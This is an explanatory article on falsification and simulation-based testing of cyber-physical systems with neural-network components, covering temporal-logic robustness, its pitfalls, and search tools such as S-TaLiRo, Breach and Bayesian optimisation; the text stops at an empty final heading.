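# Falsification and scenario testing of learned cyber-physical systems in simulation

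## Falsification and the systems it tests

Falsification is a way of testing cyber-physical systems, in which software controls a physical process through a feedback loop, as in cars, aircraft and pacemakers. The tester writes a requirement in a formal language and uses a search program to look for a simulated run that breaks it. Any such run gives the tester a concrete failure to replay and debug. A search that finds none is much harder to interpret, because it shows only that the runs it tried met the requirement.

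Engineers first used falsification on conventional control software, such as the gear-shift logic of an automatic transmission. Many newer systems also contain a learned component, usually a neural network for perception or control, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules. Engineers can seldom tell from a network's weights how it will respond to a new image, so much of the evidence about these systems has to come from running them.

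### The closed loop

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) examines an automatic emergency braking system in detail. A camera takes pictures of the road ahead, and a neural network classifies each picture by whether it contains an obstacle. A controller combines the network's output with the car's speed and its distance from the obstacle, and sets the brakes and the accelerator. Actuators apply these commands to the plant, the control engineering term for the physical system being controlled (here the vehicle and its transmission). Everything else, including the road, the light and the car in front, is the environment. The system is a closed loop because braking changes where the car will be when the camera takes its next picture, so the network's output at one moment affects its input at the next.

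Suppose a car must always stay more than 5 metres from an obstacle. A correct output from the network at one instant does not determine whether the car will meet this requirement. For example, suppose the car is driving at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle. Full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second, so it needs 25 metres to stop. The camera takes ten pictures a second, one for every 2 metres of road. If the network first recognises the obstacle at 31 metres and the controller brakes at once, the car stops 6 metres from the obstacle. If the network misses that one picture, recognises the obstacle in the next one at 29 metres, and classifies every later picture correctly, the car stops 4 metres from the obstacle and breaks the requirement. Missing a single picture at 81 metres would still have left the car ample room to stop.

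The usual measure of a classifier's quality is its error rate, the share of pictures in a fixed test set that it gets wrong. The error rate doesn't measure when the errors occur, how fast the car is going, or how the controller responds. Dreossi and colleagues separate these influences by replacing the real network with two imaginary ones, one always right and one always wrong. From some starting speeds and distances, the car violates the requirement even with perfect perception, because it is already too close to stop. The real network's mistakes can decide the outcome when the car starts from conditions that are safe with the always-right network but unsafe with the always-wrong one. Even then, a misclassification counts as a system failure only if a simulation of the whole loop ends in a violation.

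Errors can also accumulate. A talk at JuliaCon (2025), a conference on the Julia programming language, described two aircraft on a collision course, where a series of observation errors causes the avoidance controller to make bad decisions that end in a collision. To find such failures, a tester has to search over sequences of events, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length.

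### What the tester writes down

Engineers must build a simulation before any search can start, and Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan describe the standard industrial practice in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Engineers write a plant model, typically a set of differential equations for the mechanical, electrical or biological parts. They add a model of the controller and an environment model for outside influences such as turbulence, a driver's behaviour or a patient's meals. A simulator then computes from these models how the whole system evolves. The plant and controller models are usually deterministic, and the environment model contains the uncertainty. Engineers can express this uncertainty by letting the outside influences vary freely within stated limits or by drawing them from a probability distribution.

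The *system under test* is the part the tester holds responsible for failures, such as a controller, a perception module, or the full software of a vehicle. A *disturbance* is anything the tester varies to test that system. Examples include sensor noise, wind, another driver's sudden braking, and, for an artificial pancreas that doses insulin according to glucose readings, a meal. Papers on controllers tend to use the term "inputs" where papers on autonomous vehicles use "disturbances", but both terms refer to what the search can choose. A *trajectory* is the record of the system's signals over time in one simulation run.

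The *requirement* is a condition on trajectories. Testers commonly write it in signal temporal logic (STL), a language for statements about signals over time. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that requirements generally concern both the system and its environment. To test a rule against hitting pedestrians, for example, the tester has to simulate the pedestrians as well as the system. The survey also distinguishes safety properties, which require that a bad event never happens, from liveness properties, which require that a good event eventually happens. One finite run can refute a safety property, but it can't refute the claim that a car will eventually reach its destination, since the car may arrive after the simulation stops. A finite run can refute such a claim if the claim includes a deadline,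 such as coming within 10 feet of the goal within 100 seconds.

A *counterexample* is an initial condition and an input whose simulated trajectory violates the requirement. If the simulator is deterministic, anyone can replay the counterexample and see the same violation, which makes it unusually strong evidence by the standards of software testing.

### The formal problem

Write $M$ for the simulator, $x_0$ for an initial state, $u$ for an input signal over time, and $\varphi$ for the requirement. The simulator turns the first two into a trajectory, $M(x_0, u)$. The falsification problem is then to

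$$\text{find } x_0 \in X_0 \text{ and } u \in U \text{ such that } M(x_0, u) \not\models \varphi,$$

where $X_0$ is the set of permitted initial states, $U$ is the set of admissible inputs, and $\not\models$ means "does not satisfy". Admissible inputs are those that stay within limits which the tester has set in advance. A good deal hangs on these limits. If they are too wide, the search returns failures that could never happen on a road. If they are too narrow, real failures lie outside the search.

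*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) illustrates the problem with a simulated car that has an automatic transmission and starts from rest. Its speed must stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds of a 50-second run. The inputs are the throttle, between 0 and 100, and the brake, between 0 and 325. A continuous signal has infinitely many values, so the search needs an input parameterisation, a finite set of numbers that represents the signal. Here, seven evenly spaced control points describe the throttle and three describe the brake, with interpolation in between, so the search is over ten numbers.

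Two candidate inputs in which the driver never brakes show how narrow the difference between passing and failing can be. With full throttle at the first three control points and none afterwards, the car peaks at 119.6 within the 20-second window and passes 120 shortly after it closes, which the requirement allows. With full throttle throughout, the car reaches 120.2 at the twentieth second, so that input is a counterexample. A pass-or-fail result would not show how close the first candidate came to failing, so most search tools score each trajectory by its margin, or robustness, and look for inputs that reduce it.

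Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan contrast falsification with formal verification. Verification seeks a proof that *every* permitted pair of initial state and input satisfies the requirement, while falsification seeks *one* pair that violates it. For a given model, exactly one of the two exists. Either search can still be what they call inconclusive, because a verifier may fail to find a proof for a safe system and a falsifier may fail to find a violation in an unsafe one.

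### Three tasks

An engineer may want to know more than whether a system has failed. Corso and colleagues divide the field into three tasks, using $\mathbf{x}$ for a sequence of disturbances, $f(\mathbf{x})$ for the resulting trajectory, and $\psi$ for the safety property.

Falsification in the strict sense means finding any $\mathbf{x}$ for which $f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$. It requires limits on the disturbances but no probabilities. Finding such an $\mathbf{x}$ shows that the system can fail in this simulator under these limits. This is enough to show that the design has a flaw, and it often helps an engineer find the flaw, but it does not show how often the failure would occur. In the braking example, a falsifier might well return a run in which the network misses twenty pictures in a row.

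Most-likely failure analysis adds a model $p(\mathbf{x})$ of how probable each sequence of disturbances is, which experts can write by hand or engineers can fit to recorded data. The task is to find

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

If misses are rare and independent, this search would favour the run with the single missed picture at 31 metres. The result helps an engineer decide what to repair first, provided that $p$ resembles the world, but it describes only one trajectory. In a discrete model with a thousand other failures, each half as likely as the top one, those failures together are five hundred times as probable as the one the search returns.

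Estimating the probability of failure means adding up all the ways to fail, each with its weight:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbb{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right],$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the average runs over disturbances drawn from $p$. Corso and colleagues observe that for many applications nobody can design a system that never violates its safety property, so a failure rate becomes the useful measure, and they consider it important for acceptance and certification. The evidence is a number with an interval of uncertainty around it. It depends on $p$ even more heavily than the most likely failure does, because an error anywhere in the distribution can shift the total. It is also expensive. If one run in a million fails, plain random sampling turns up one failure per million simulations on average, and a usable estimate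 needs many failures.

A counterexample cannot support a claim about accident rates. A system with a low estimated accident rate can still have a counterexample that reveals a fault an engineer would want to fix immediately.

### Why testers treat the system as a black box

Most falsification tools feed inputs to a simulator and record the outputs, without using any information about what happens inside. Corso and colleagues define a black box as a system whose model is unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly, and both cases are common in practice. Dreossi and colleagues note that engineers often build these systems in C, C++ or Simulink (a graphical modelling environment from MathWorks), which lack clear formal semantics, and include third-party components that are opaque or poorly specified. A simulator's owner may also withhold its internal state for privacy reasons. A neural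 network does have equations, and existing methods can prove properties of small networks from their weights, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for these methods.

A system with few state variables can still be too complex for formal analysis. In *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011) describe a transmission model with 69 blocks but only two continuous state variables, the speeds of the vehicle and the engine. The formal analysis tools of the time could not handle its look-up tables and input-dependent switching. The paper's falsification method needed only the ability to simulate the model. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) sets a broader condition, requiring only that testers can run experiments on the system,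 either in simulation or physically.

Proving safety also has a limit in principle. A hybrid system mixes continuous change with discrete switching, as a thermostat does when room temperature drifts and the heater turns on or off at set thresholds. Whether a hybrid system can ever reach a bad state is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can take every such system and always halt with the right answer. Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues (1995), in *What's decidable about hybrid automata?*, proved this even for a simple class, finite-state machines with clocks and a single stopwatch. The theorem concerns whole classes of systems, so it does not rule out proofs about particular ones. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan cite several for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Falsification does not get around the theorem, since it does not try to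 prove that a system is safe.

### A short history

Fainekos and Pappas made guided search possible in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals* (2009) by giving formulas of metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL, a numerical value instead of just true or false. Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues used random sampling to lower that value in *Monte-carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems* (2010). Alexandre Donzé's toolbox Breach appeared in the same year.

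The toolbox S-TaLiRo followed in 2011 and extended the method to arbitrary Simulink models, which Breach did not yet support, according to S-TaLiRo's developers Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues. They demonstrated it on a model of a building with ten rooms and four heaters. S-TaLiRo found starting temperatures between 17 and 18 degrees and an input signal that together drove a room below its permitted minimum. Sankaranarayanan, one of the toolbox's developers, also worked with colleagues to test artificial pancreas controllers using falsification. One of these controllers has undergone outpatient clinical trials, according to Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan.

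Falsification research began to include learned components around 2017. By then, researchers had found many ways to fool an image classifier with small changes to a picture, but they had tested the classifier alone. Dreossi and colleagues presented their braking study as, to their knowledge, the first to falsify temporal-logic requirements on a closed loop that contains a learned component. Other groups connected falsification tools to game engines and robotics simulators, which could supply the camera images. Researchers also built tools for neural-network controllers. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, singles out FalsifyAI, which chooses new tests partly to explore controller behaviour that earlier tests did not cover.

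In September 2026 Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues used a large language model to conduct the search. The model uses the signal names and the results of earlier runs to propose the next input. The simulator still runs every proposed input, and a separate program checks each trajectory against the formula.

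## Turning a temporal-logic requirement into a number to minimise

Robustness, the number that guides the search, decreases as a trajectory gets closer to violating a signal temporal logic (STL) formula and becomes negative once the trajectory violates it. The rules for computing robustness follow STL's grammar.

### The grammar of STL

The smallest formula is a predicate, a condition on the signals at one moment. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues write predicates in the form $h(\mathbf{x}(t)) \ge 0$, where $\mathbf{x}(t)$ contains the signal values at time $t$. For a speed limit of 120, $h$ is 120 minus the speed. The grammar also contains the constant "true", which always holds.

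Larger formulas combine smaller ones with three basic operators. "Not" ($\neg\varphi$) requires $\varphi$ to be false, and "and" ($\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2$) requires both parts to hold. "Until" ($\varphi_1 \mathbf{U}_{[a,b]} \varphi_2$) requires $\varphi_2$ to hold at some moment between $a$ and $b$ seconds from now, and $\varphi_1$ to hold from now up to that moment. The remaining operators are shorthand for combinations of these. They include "or" ($\vee$), "implies" ($\to$), "eventually" ($\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi$), which requires $\varphi$ to hold at least once in the interval, and "always" ($\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi$), which requires it to hold throughout.

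Temporal operators can be nested. One benchmark simulates a line of five cars and requires $\mathbf{G}_{[0,70]}\mathbf{F}_{[0,30]}(y_5 - y_4 \ge 15)$, where $y_4$ and $y_5$ are the positions of two neighbouring cars. For every moment in the first 70 seconds, the gap between them must be at least 15 at some point in the following 30 seconds. Checking the requirement therefore takes at most 70 + 30 = 100 seconds of simulated time.

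### From formula to number

Robustness, written $\rho$, gives a predicate $\mu$ the value of its margin $h$ and replaces each logical operator with an arithmetical one:

$$\begin{aligned}
\rho(\mu, t) &= h(\mathbf{x}(t)) \\
\rho(\neg\varphi, t) &= -\rho(\varphi, t) \\
\rho(\varphi_1 \wedge \varphi_2, t) &= \min\big(\rho(\varphi_1, t),\, \rho(\varphi_2, t)\big) \\
\rho(\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\varphi, t) &= \inf_{t' \in t+[a,b]} \rho(\varphi, t') \\
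\rho(\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\varphi, t) &= \sup_{t' \in t+[a,b]} \rho(\varphi, t') \\
\rho(\varphi_1 \mathbf{U}_{[a,b]} \varphi_2, t) &= \sup_{t' \in t+[a,b]} \min\Big(\rho(\varphi_2, t'),\, \inf_{t'' \in [t,t']} \rho(\varphi_1, t'')\Big)
\end{aligned}$$

The infimum and supremum extend the minimum and maximum to signals that approach an extreme value without reaching it. An "always" formula must hold at every moment, so its value is the smallest margin over time. An "eventually" formula needs to hold only once, so its value is the largest margin. Similarly, "or" needs only one of its two parts to hold, so it takes the larger of their values.

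The robustness of an "until" requirement is the highest score among all permitted moments for the switch, where each moment's score is the smaller of two margins. Suppose a car must stay more than 5 metres behind the car ahead until its own speed falls below 10 metres per second, which must happen within 6 seconds. After 4 seconds, its speed is 9 metres per second and the smallest gap so far is 7 metres, so the margins are 1 and 2 and the score is 1. After 6 seconds, its speed is 6 metres per second and the smallest gap so far is 5.5 metres, so the margins are 4 and 0.5 and the score is 0.5. If these were the only two candidate moments, the robustness would be 1.

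### What the sign and the size guarantee

Fainekos and Pappas proved that a trajectory with positive robustness satisfies the formula and one with negative robustness violates it. A trajectory with zero robustness may do either, because a point on the boundary of a permitted set is at distance zero from the boundary whether or not the set includes that point. For example, Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues write the simulated car's speed limit as "at most 120", while Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) write it as "below 120" in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, which gives the results of a yearly contest between falsification tools. A car that peaks at exactly 120 satisfies the first version and violates the second, but its robustness is zero under both.

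Fainekos and Pappas showed that the size of the number also gives a margin within which the verdict stays the same. If a signal has robustness $\varepsilon \neq 0$, every signal less than $|\varepsilon|$ away from it gets the same verdict, where the distance between two signals is the largest gap between them at any moment. This result requires each predicate to stand for a set of permitted states, and its value to be the distance from the current state to the edge of that set, positive inside and negative outside.

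A raw margin $h$ need not equal the distance to a violation. Suppose the gap $y_5 - y_4$ must stay at or below 40 and is currently 30. The margin is 10, but the requirement fails if $y_5$ rises and $y_4$ falls by just over 5 each. The distance to a violation, measured by the largest change in any one signal, is therefore 5. A raw margin guarantees that the requirement will still hold after any smaller change in the state only if $h$ never changes by more than the state does.

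Even with proper distances, robustness can understate how safe a trajectory is. Fainekos and Pappas consider a signal that stays at 0 and must always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal would have to move by 2 to break the requirement, but its robustness is only 1 because the rule for "or" measures each range separately.

The theorem compares trajectories, but a tester chooses inputs. If an engineer can show that all starting points near the simulated one lead to trajectories within some distance $\delta$ of the simulated trajectory, and the robustness exceeds $\delta$, then one simulation is enough to establish that all those trajectories satisfy the requirement. A tester with a black-box simulator normally has no such $\delta$, so a large margin in one run does not rule out a failure from a slightly different input. A small positive margin can still show a developer where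 to look next, so Annapureddy and colleagues built S-TaLiRo to return the least robust trajectory it has found when time runs out.

### A speed limit worked through

With robustness defined, the search for a counterexample becomes a minimisation:

$$\min_{x_0,\,u}\; \rho\big(\varphi,\, M(x_0, u),\, 0\big)$$

Any value below zero ends the search. For the automatic-transmission car, the requirement is $\mathbf{G}_{[0,20]}(\text{speed} \le 120)$, which the benchmark calls AT1, and the rules above reduce to

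$$\rho = \inf_{t \in [0,20]} \big(120 - \text{speed}(t)\big) = 120 - \sup_{t \in [0,20]} \text{speed}(t).$$

The near miss described earlier, which applies full throttle at only the first three of the seven control points, peaks at 119.6 and has a robustness of about +0.42. Full throttle at all seven points takes the car to 120.2 and gives a robustness of about −0.21.

The spacing of the control points explains the difference. They divide 50 seconds evenly, so the third throttle point falls at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25. In the near miss, the throttle is closing between those two points during the last 3.3 seconds of the window. Raising the fourth point to 100 is enough to produce the violation, because the interpolation then holds the throttle fully open until 25 seconds. The sixth and seventh points come too late to affect the result, so adjusting them wastes simulations.

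The input parameterisation therefore determines which failures a search can find. With only three control points for the brake, 25 seconds apart, no candidate contains a half-second tap on the brake. More control points would allow one but would enlarge the search space. In one configuration that Khandait and colleagues report for the same car, the tool FalCAuN places a control point every 2 seconds but allows only three throttle values and two brake values. A simulated F-16 aircraft in the same contest has no time-varying input, so the search varies only its three starting angles.

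Coarse signals are often enough in practice. The search method in *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) is based on the observation that simple signals either solve typical benchmark problems immediately or need only small changes to do so. This observation is limited to benchmarks, and the simplest signals would miss a failure that needs three well-timed pedal movements. Under the contest rules, entrants who choose their own parameterisation must also justify it from the problem statement and may not build in knowledge of the answer.

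### Why the number is hard to minimise

Minimum and maximum operations keep only one value, so the robustness of a whole run depends on one signal at one instant, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues call the critical time. In both runs above, the critical time is the twentieth second. When a small change of input moves the critical time to another part of the run, the slope of the objective changes abruptly, so methods that follow a smooth gradient can fail. The objective can also have many local minima. Most tools use optimisers that need no derivatives.

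The margin is flat over some regions of the input space. Several requirements for the same car concern gear changes, for example that the car must stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Because gears are whole numbers, large sets of inputs share exactly the same margin, so comparing margins within a set doesn't show which direction to search.

Signals in different units cause what researchers call the scale problem. Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, illustrate it with the requirement that whenever the engine turns faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), the car must be moving faster than 20. "Implies" means "either the first part is false or the second is true", so the robustness is

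$$\inf_{t \in [0,30]} \max\big(4000 - \text{rpm}(t),\; \text{speed}(t) - 20\big).$$

When the engine turns at 2,500 rpm and the speed is 30, the engine part is 1,500 and the speed part is 10, so the maximum is 1,500. Slowing the car to 21 leaves the maximum at 1,500, although the car is now almost slow enough for a violation. At a speed of 30, the speed part affects the number only once the engine passes 3,990 rpm. The number therefore guides the search towards revving the engine but gives it almost no guidance to keep the car slow at the same time. If an engineer recorded revolutions per hour instead, the threshold would become 240,000 and the imbalance would be sixty times worse, with no change to the car or the requirement.

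An "and" can also hide a signal. Suppose someone adds to AT1 a redundant check that the gear stays below 5, in a car with only four gears. Every run that reaches fourth gear then has a gear margin of 1, so its robustness is exactly 1 unless the speed peaks above 119, which makes the objective almost entirely flat.

The problem is common because, as Zhang and colleagues note, most industrial requirements have the form "whenever this trigger occurs, that countermeasure follows". The trigger and the countermeasure usually involve different signals.

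### Changing the objective

The obvious remedy is to divide each margin by its signal's range before comparing them. If engine speed runs from 0 to 4,800 and road speed from 0 to 120, the two parts in the example become 0.31 and 0.08. The speed part now starts to count at 3,600 rpm instead of 3,990, which helps, although the two signals still have unequal influence. The method also needs the signal ranges, which may be guesses for a black box.

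A cruder approach scales only the final result. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) gives the example of a formula satisfied if speed stays below 50 for 10 seconds or the engine exceeds 2,700 rpm within 30 seconds. On one run the robustness is 45, which comes from the speed part. Dividing by the largest possible engine margin, 2,100, gives about 0.02, which wrongly makes the run look close to a violation. The paper proposes scaling by the range of whichever part supplied the value, here at most 50, which would give 0.9. But the raw margins still determine which part supplies the value, so a large engine margin can still prevent the speed margin from affecting the result.

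Other researchers replace the hard minimum with a smooth approximation, such as

$$\operatorname{softmin}_k(a_1, \dots, a_n) = -\frac{1}{k} \log \sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-k a_i}.$$

Every margin now affects the result, which gives gradient methods a useful gradient, but the sign of the result is no longer reliable. If two moments each have a margin of 0.42, the result is 0.35 when $k = 10$ but −0.27 when $k = 1$, which falsely indicates a violation. A tool that searches with a smooth objective therefore has to check any supposed counterexample against the exact formula.

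Cumulative semantics add up or average margins over time, so a run that stays close to a violation for ten seconds scores differently from one that comes close for an instant. In *Falsification of Signal-Based Specifications for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lidén Eddeland (2019) tested alternative objectives, including an additive one, on academic benchmarks and on models from Volvo Cars. He concluded that no single objective always works best, and that the difficulty is knowing which properties of a system matter.

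Zhang and colleagues' search picks one part of the formula and tries to lower its margin. It then decides which part to work on next from the progress it made, measured against that part's own earlier values, so it never compares the two parts' margins with each other. In their experiments, changing the units barely affected this method.

QB-robustness, which the tool ForeSee uses, builds the same idea into the definition of the number. It measures one chosen part of the formula quantitatively and checks the other parts only for truth. A second requirement on the transmission car shows why this helps: if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first 4 seconds. To violate it, the car must accelerate quickly while keeping its engine speed low. Under ordinary robustness, a parked car with its engine idling scores 35, while a car that passes 35 within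 4 seconds but whose engine peaks at 3,200 rpm scores 200. The parked car is therefore wrongly rated as closer to failing.

If QB-robustness measures the engine part, any run in which the speed stays below 35 scores plus infinity, because the requirement already holds. For the remaining runs, the value is the engine's peak minus 3,000, so the second car still scores 200 and the parked car is no longer a candidate for the minimum. The sign still matches the verdict. However, the search cannot distinguish between runs with an infinite score, and some choices of part guide it much better than others. ForeSee tries several parts and gives more simulations to those that make progress.

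Causation monitoring addresses the loss of information over time. For an "always" requirement, one bad moment early in a run fixes the value until something worse happens, so the value does not show whether later inputs are moving the system towards a violation. Khandait and colleagues describe CRLFal, a tool that estimates at each step of a run how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. It uses these estimates as rewards for a learning program that chooses the next input.

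### Sampled signals and continuous time

Requirements usually concern continuous time, but a simulator returns values at separate instants. The tool will therefore miss a violation of an "always" formula if the signal breaks the limit only between samples, and it will report a false violation of an "eventually" formula if that is the only time the signal meets the target.

Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robust Sampling for MITL Specifications*, introduced a way to test continuous-time requirements using only sampled data, and their later work on robustness extended it. The method requires that the signal cannot change between samples by more than the robustness computed from them, and that the samples are dense enough for the formula's time bounds. The contest lists a step of 0.01 seconds for the transmission car. If the car's speed cannot change by more than 20 per second, it changes by at most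 0.2 between samples, so the near miss with a margin of 0.42 also passes in continuous time. With one sample per second, the speed could change by up to 20 between samples, and the same margin would not be enough to establish a pass.

Time bounds can fail more abruptly when samples are too far apart. The gear requirements count a shift when the car is out of a gear now and in it between 0.001 and 0.1 seconds later. With samples half a second apart, no sample falls in that interval, and the supremum over an empty set is minus infinity by convention. The formula therefore never detects a shift, and every run passes.

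Such discrepancies occur in real results. FalCAuN converts signals into sequences of discrete symbols, and Khandait and colleagues could not confirm some of its counterexamples under the standard semantics, as they had partly expected. In a different benchmark, their checker rejected test inputs with a throttle angle of exactly 61.2 degrees because the rules required an angle below 61.2. The original values were slightly below the limit but had been rounded up in the results file.

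### Counterexamples that nobody needs

A search minimises a number computed from the formula the engineer wrote, which may not express what the engineer meant. In the counterexample to AT1, the driver holds the throttle fully open from a standstill, and the car accelerates slightly faster than the formula allows. Whether that is a defect depends on why the limit is 120. The contest rules also permit full throttle and full braking at once, so a search may return a counterexample that uses both.

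The permitted inputs must leave the controller able to satisfy the formula. One benchmark uses a neural network to control the position of a levitating magnet. Whenever the magnet is too far from its target, it must come within tolerance in the next 2 seconds and stay there for 1 second. If the tester could move the target a long way every half second, no controller could pass, because the target would never stay still for a full second. The rules therefore require at least 3 seconds between changes.

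Passing runs need the same scrutiny. In the transmission car, the requirement on the car's speed in the first 4 seconds no longer applies once the engine exceeds 3,000 rpm, so the run passes however fast the car went. A robustness of 1,500 on such a run measures only how far the engine speed was from the range where the requirement applies, though it looks like a wide safety margin.

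## How the search tools look for a violation

Falsification tools share a basic loop. The tool generates a list of numbers, such as the ten control points for the throttle and brake of the automatic-transmission car, and interpolates them into input signals. The simulator turns the signals into a trajectory, and a monitor computes the trajectory's robustness. If the robustness is negative, the tool reports a counterexample and stops. Otherwise it tries another list, until it reaches its simulation budget, the largest number of simulations it may run.

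The tools differ in how they choose the next list. This choice does not affect the value of a counterexample, because every candidate is simulated and checked against the formula in the same way. It matters a great deal when a search finds nothing, since a different tool might have found a violation within the same budget.

The simplest method is uniform random sampling, which ignores earlier results. Researchers use it as a baseline for more elaborate methods, which are designed to improve on it by learning from each simulation.

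### Direct optimisation

S-TaLiRo and Breach, both MATLAB toolboxes, pass the robustness to a general-purpose optimiser. One of the optimisers that S-TaLiRo's users can choose is simulated annealing, which makes a random change to the current candidate and simulates the result. It always moves to the new candidate if the robustness has fallen. If the robustness has risen, it still moves with probability

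$$p = \exp\left(-\frac{\rho_{\text{new}} - \rho_{\text{old}}}{T}\right),$$

where $T$ is a "temperature" that the tool lowers as the search goes on.

Suppose the current candidate is the near miss on the car's speed limit, with a robustness of 0.42, and the changed candidate scores 5.42. At a temperature of 10, $p = e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$. The tool draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gets 0.35, which is below 0.61, so it moves to the worse candidate. At a temperature of 1, $p = e^{-5} \approx 0.007$, and the tool would almost certainly keep the current candidate. The tool accepts worse candidates early in the search so that it can escape a local minimum, then refuses them later so that it can settle into a promising region.

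The right temperature depends on the units of the requirement. If the formula limits engine speed, a candidate 50 revolutions per minute worse than the current one is hardly different from it, yet at a temperature of 10 the tool would accept it with a probability of only 0.007.

The cross-entropy method draws a batch of candidate inputs from a probability distribution, simulates them all, keeps the fraction with the lowest robustness, and refits the distribution to those. If most of the kept candidates had the throttle above 80 at the first control point, the next batch will concentrate there. The distribution can narrow around the wrong region if the early batches contain no candidate near a failure. Ant colony optimisation also tests many candidates at a time and biases later ones towards values that gave low robustness earlier.

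Annapureddy and colleagues demonstrated S-TaLiRo on a heating example in which the search covered fourteen numbers: ten starting temperatures and four control points for the input signal. The model could switch between 3,360 discrete modes, and the search found a counterexample with a robustness of −0.429. The tool needed only a Simulink model with input ports (or a MATLAB function), the permitted ranges and the formula, with no information about the modes.

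Breach has used the Nelder–Mead method, which keeps one more candidate than there are numbers to choose (eleven for the transmission car). At each step it replaces the worst candidate with its mirror image on the far side of the others, then stretches or shrinks the group depending on the result. Later versions added CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy). It draws each generation of candidates from a normal distribution, moves the centre towards the best ones, and stretches the distribution along directions that have lowered the robustness.

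Mathesen, Pedrielli and Fainekos write in *Efficient Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Multiple Conjunctive Requirements* that simulated annealing, ant colony optimisation and cross-entropy explore widely but use many simulations, and that some of these methods have many settings that are hard to tune. They say Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES use fewer simulations but often get stuck in a local minimum.

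An engineer who knows the system can help guide the search. ATheNA, a toolbox built on S-TaLiRo, minimises a weighted average of the robustness and a score the engineer writes by hand. For the speed limit AT1, Khandait and colleagues report a hand-written score that rewards a high throttle in the first 17 seconds and a light brake in the first 25. ATheNA's team wrote such scores by reverse-engineering each benchmark model. For two of the gear requirements, they gave the robustness a weight of zero, so only the hand-written score guided the search, and the formula was used only to check the result.

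### From S-TaLiRo to Ψ-TaLiRo

Ψ-TaLiRo is the Python counterpart of S-TaLiRo. Thibeault, Anderson and colleagues (2021) explain in *PSY-TaLiRo* that robotics researchers increasingly wrote their systems in Python, and that calling Python from MATLAB was slow and caused compatibility problems. Ψ-TaLiRo keeps S-TaLiRo's structure, in which the user supplies a system, a formula, an optimiser and a set of options, and can replace any of them without changing the others.

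The system can be any Python function that accepts starting values, a list of times and the input values at those times, and returns a trajectory. The function can call Simulink through MATLAB's Python library or control another program. Thibeault and colleagues used such a function to fly simulated missions with PX4, an autopilot for small drones, and tested whether the drone stayed out of forbidden zones. The tool's first release included uniform random sampling and two annealing-type optimisers. It could stop at the first violation or keep searching for the lowest robustness until the budget ran out.

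### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation suits systems whose simulations take minutes or hours, because it uses extra computation to choose each input carefully. It fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to all the runs so far. For any untested input $x$, the model gives a predicted robustness $\hat h(x)$ and a standard deviation $\hat s(x)$, which is small near inputs already simulated and large far from them.

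The tool then simulates the input with the highest expected improvement, the average amount by which it should beat the lowest robustness so far, $y^*$:

$$\mathrm{EI}(x) = (y^* - \hat h)\,\Phi(z) + \hat s\,\phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{y^* - \hat h}{\hat s},$$

where $\Phi$ and $\phi$ are the cumulative distribution and the density of the standard normal distribution. Suppose the lowest robustness so far is 10. One untested input has a prediction of 9 with a standard deviation of 1, which gives an expected improvement of 1.08. Another has a prediction of 14 with a standard deviation of 8, which gives 1.58. The tool simulates the second input, although its prediction is worse, because the model is so unsure about it that a very low value is quite possible.

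Engineers usually have several requirements for one system, and they can compute the robustness of all of them from a single trajectory. If they join the requirements with "and" and fit one Gaussian process to the minimum, the requirement with the smallest margin hides the others, as with the redundant gear check on the transmission car. Mathesen and colleagues instead fit a separate Gaussian process to each requirement. For each one, their algorithm, minBO, finds the input with the highest expected improvement over the lowest value seen on any requirement. It then simulates the best of these inputs. In a small example with three functions, the lowest point is at 0.72. After the same four samples, the method with one Gaussian process would try 0.4 next, while minBO would try 0.67.

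ConBO-LS, an optimiser in Ψ-TaLiRo, continues this approach. It also uses dependencies between requirements, so a run that nearly violates one can provide information about another. It selects a subset of requirements that look easiest to violate, and when it finds a counterexample to one, it removes that requirement and carries on with the rest. In the contest that Khandait and colleagues report, it begins with 100 sampled inputs and shares a budget of 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for a model. With only one requirement, it reduces to ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

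Gaussian processes normally assume that similar inputs have similar robustness, which is a poor assumption for a car whose robustness jumps when the gear changes. The main step in fitting one also takes time proportional to the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs makes that step take eight times as long. This hardly matters if each simulation takes an hour, but with a fast simulator, fitting can take longer than the simulations it saves.

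### Searching a cheap approximation

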